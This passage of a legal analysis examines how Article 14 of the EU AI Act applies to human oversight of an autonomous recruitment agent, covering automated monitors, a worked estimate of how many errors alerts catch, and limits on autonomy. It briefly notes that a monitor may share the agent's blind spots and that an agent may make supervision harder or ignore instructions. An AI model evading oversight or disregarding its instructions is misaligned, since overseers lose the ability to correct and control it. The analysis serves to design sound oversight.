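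Some systems act so fast that a person can only oversee individual actions in advance. In Baum and Laux's example, a car brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to correct it, but a person can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. Where someone can still step in, an agenda alone is not enough, because Article 14(4)(e) requires that a person be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it. Baum and colleagues accept this and present their approach as an addition to live intervention, with escalation triggers that bring a person back in.

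### What an automated monitor may do

A recruiter cannot watch 1,400 actions for signs of trouble, so a provider may add software that watches the agent and alerts a person. Article 14 allows for this. Paragraph 1 mentions human-machine interface tools, and paragraph 3 allows measures that the provider builds into the system. But paragraph 1 also requires that *natural persons* can oversee the system, so the software can only assist a human overseer.

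The monitor may compare every action with the agenda, count patterns across thousands of applications, hold an email, or pause the agent. Holding an email is especially useful when an alert alone would come too late, because it can give the recruiter until the next day to decide.

The recruiter must keep the power to decide what happens to the applicant, to overrule both the agent and the monitor, and to stop using the agent. They also need to know what the monitor can miss. If the monitor clears 1,300 actions and nobody examines any of them, only software is overseeing that part of the work.

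An alert prevents an error only if the monitor flags it and the recruiter then recognises it:

*share of errors caught = share the monitor flags × share of flagged errors the recruiter recognises*

Suppose 28 of the 1,400 actions are wrong. The monitor flags 21 of them (75%), along with 5% of the 1,372 correct actions, or about 69. The recruiter receives 90 alerts, fewer than a quarter of which are justified, and needs 6 hours to review them at 4 minutes each. If they recognise 80% of the flagged errors, they catch about 17 of the 28, or 60%. A more sensitive monitor would flag more errors but also raise more false alarms, which could again leave the recruiter with too much to review.

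The 7 errors the monitor missed will reach applicants unless somebody also checks a random sample of unflagged actions before they take effect. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss more, because it may not recognise the Portuguese diploma either. An agent can also behave in ways that make supervision harder, so Nannini and colleagues recommend constraints outside the model that do not depend on the model following instructions.

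### When nobody can act in time

If no arrangement gives a person enough time, the provider should first narrow the agent's autonomy. The text strongly supports this, since Article 9(5) puts reducing risk through design before other measures and Article 14(1) makes effective oversight a design requirement. The provider could let the recruitment agent draft rejections but give it no technical means of sending them. Telling it not to send them would be weaker, because it might not follow the instruction.

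Some systems, such as emergency braking, would be useless if they had to wait for a person, and the draft standard seems to allow for such cases. The provider may then have to rely on other safeguards and justify the remaining risk. Article 14 only partly supports this approach. The abilities in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Nannini and colleagues infer that a person need not be able to intervene before each action if the remaining risk is acceptable without it. But paragraph 1 makes no exception for fast systems. Fixed limits and automatic shutdowns can reduce the overseer's work, but somebody must still be able to monitor the system, change its limits and take it out of use.

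If that is impossible too, or the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not market the system for the high-risk use. This follows from the provider's duty to ensure that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, not from an explicit ban in Article 14.

Nannini and colleagues reach this conclusion for high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace, because the provider cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. They described this as the current legal position in April 2026, before the EU postponed the rules. It will become a legal obstacle for new recruitment agents in December 2027. Baum and colleagues also recommend delaying the deployment of high-risk agents that cannot meet their conditions, but leave open whether deploying one anyway would breach Article 14, because that depends on the case.

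The EU's ethics group and its chief scientific advisors also recommend caution. Their joint statement of November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where AI is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse. The statement is advisory and does not change what Article 14 requires.

A provider that cannot make its recruitment agent possible for humans to oversee could still sell a version that only books interviews with people a recruiter has already chosen. It would have to remove the screening function and stop advertising that function.
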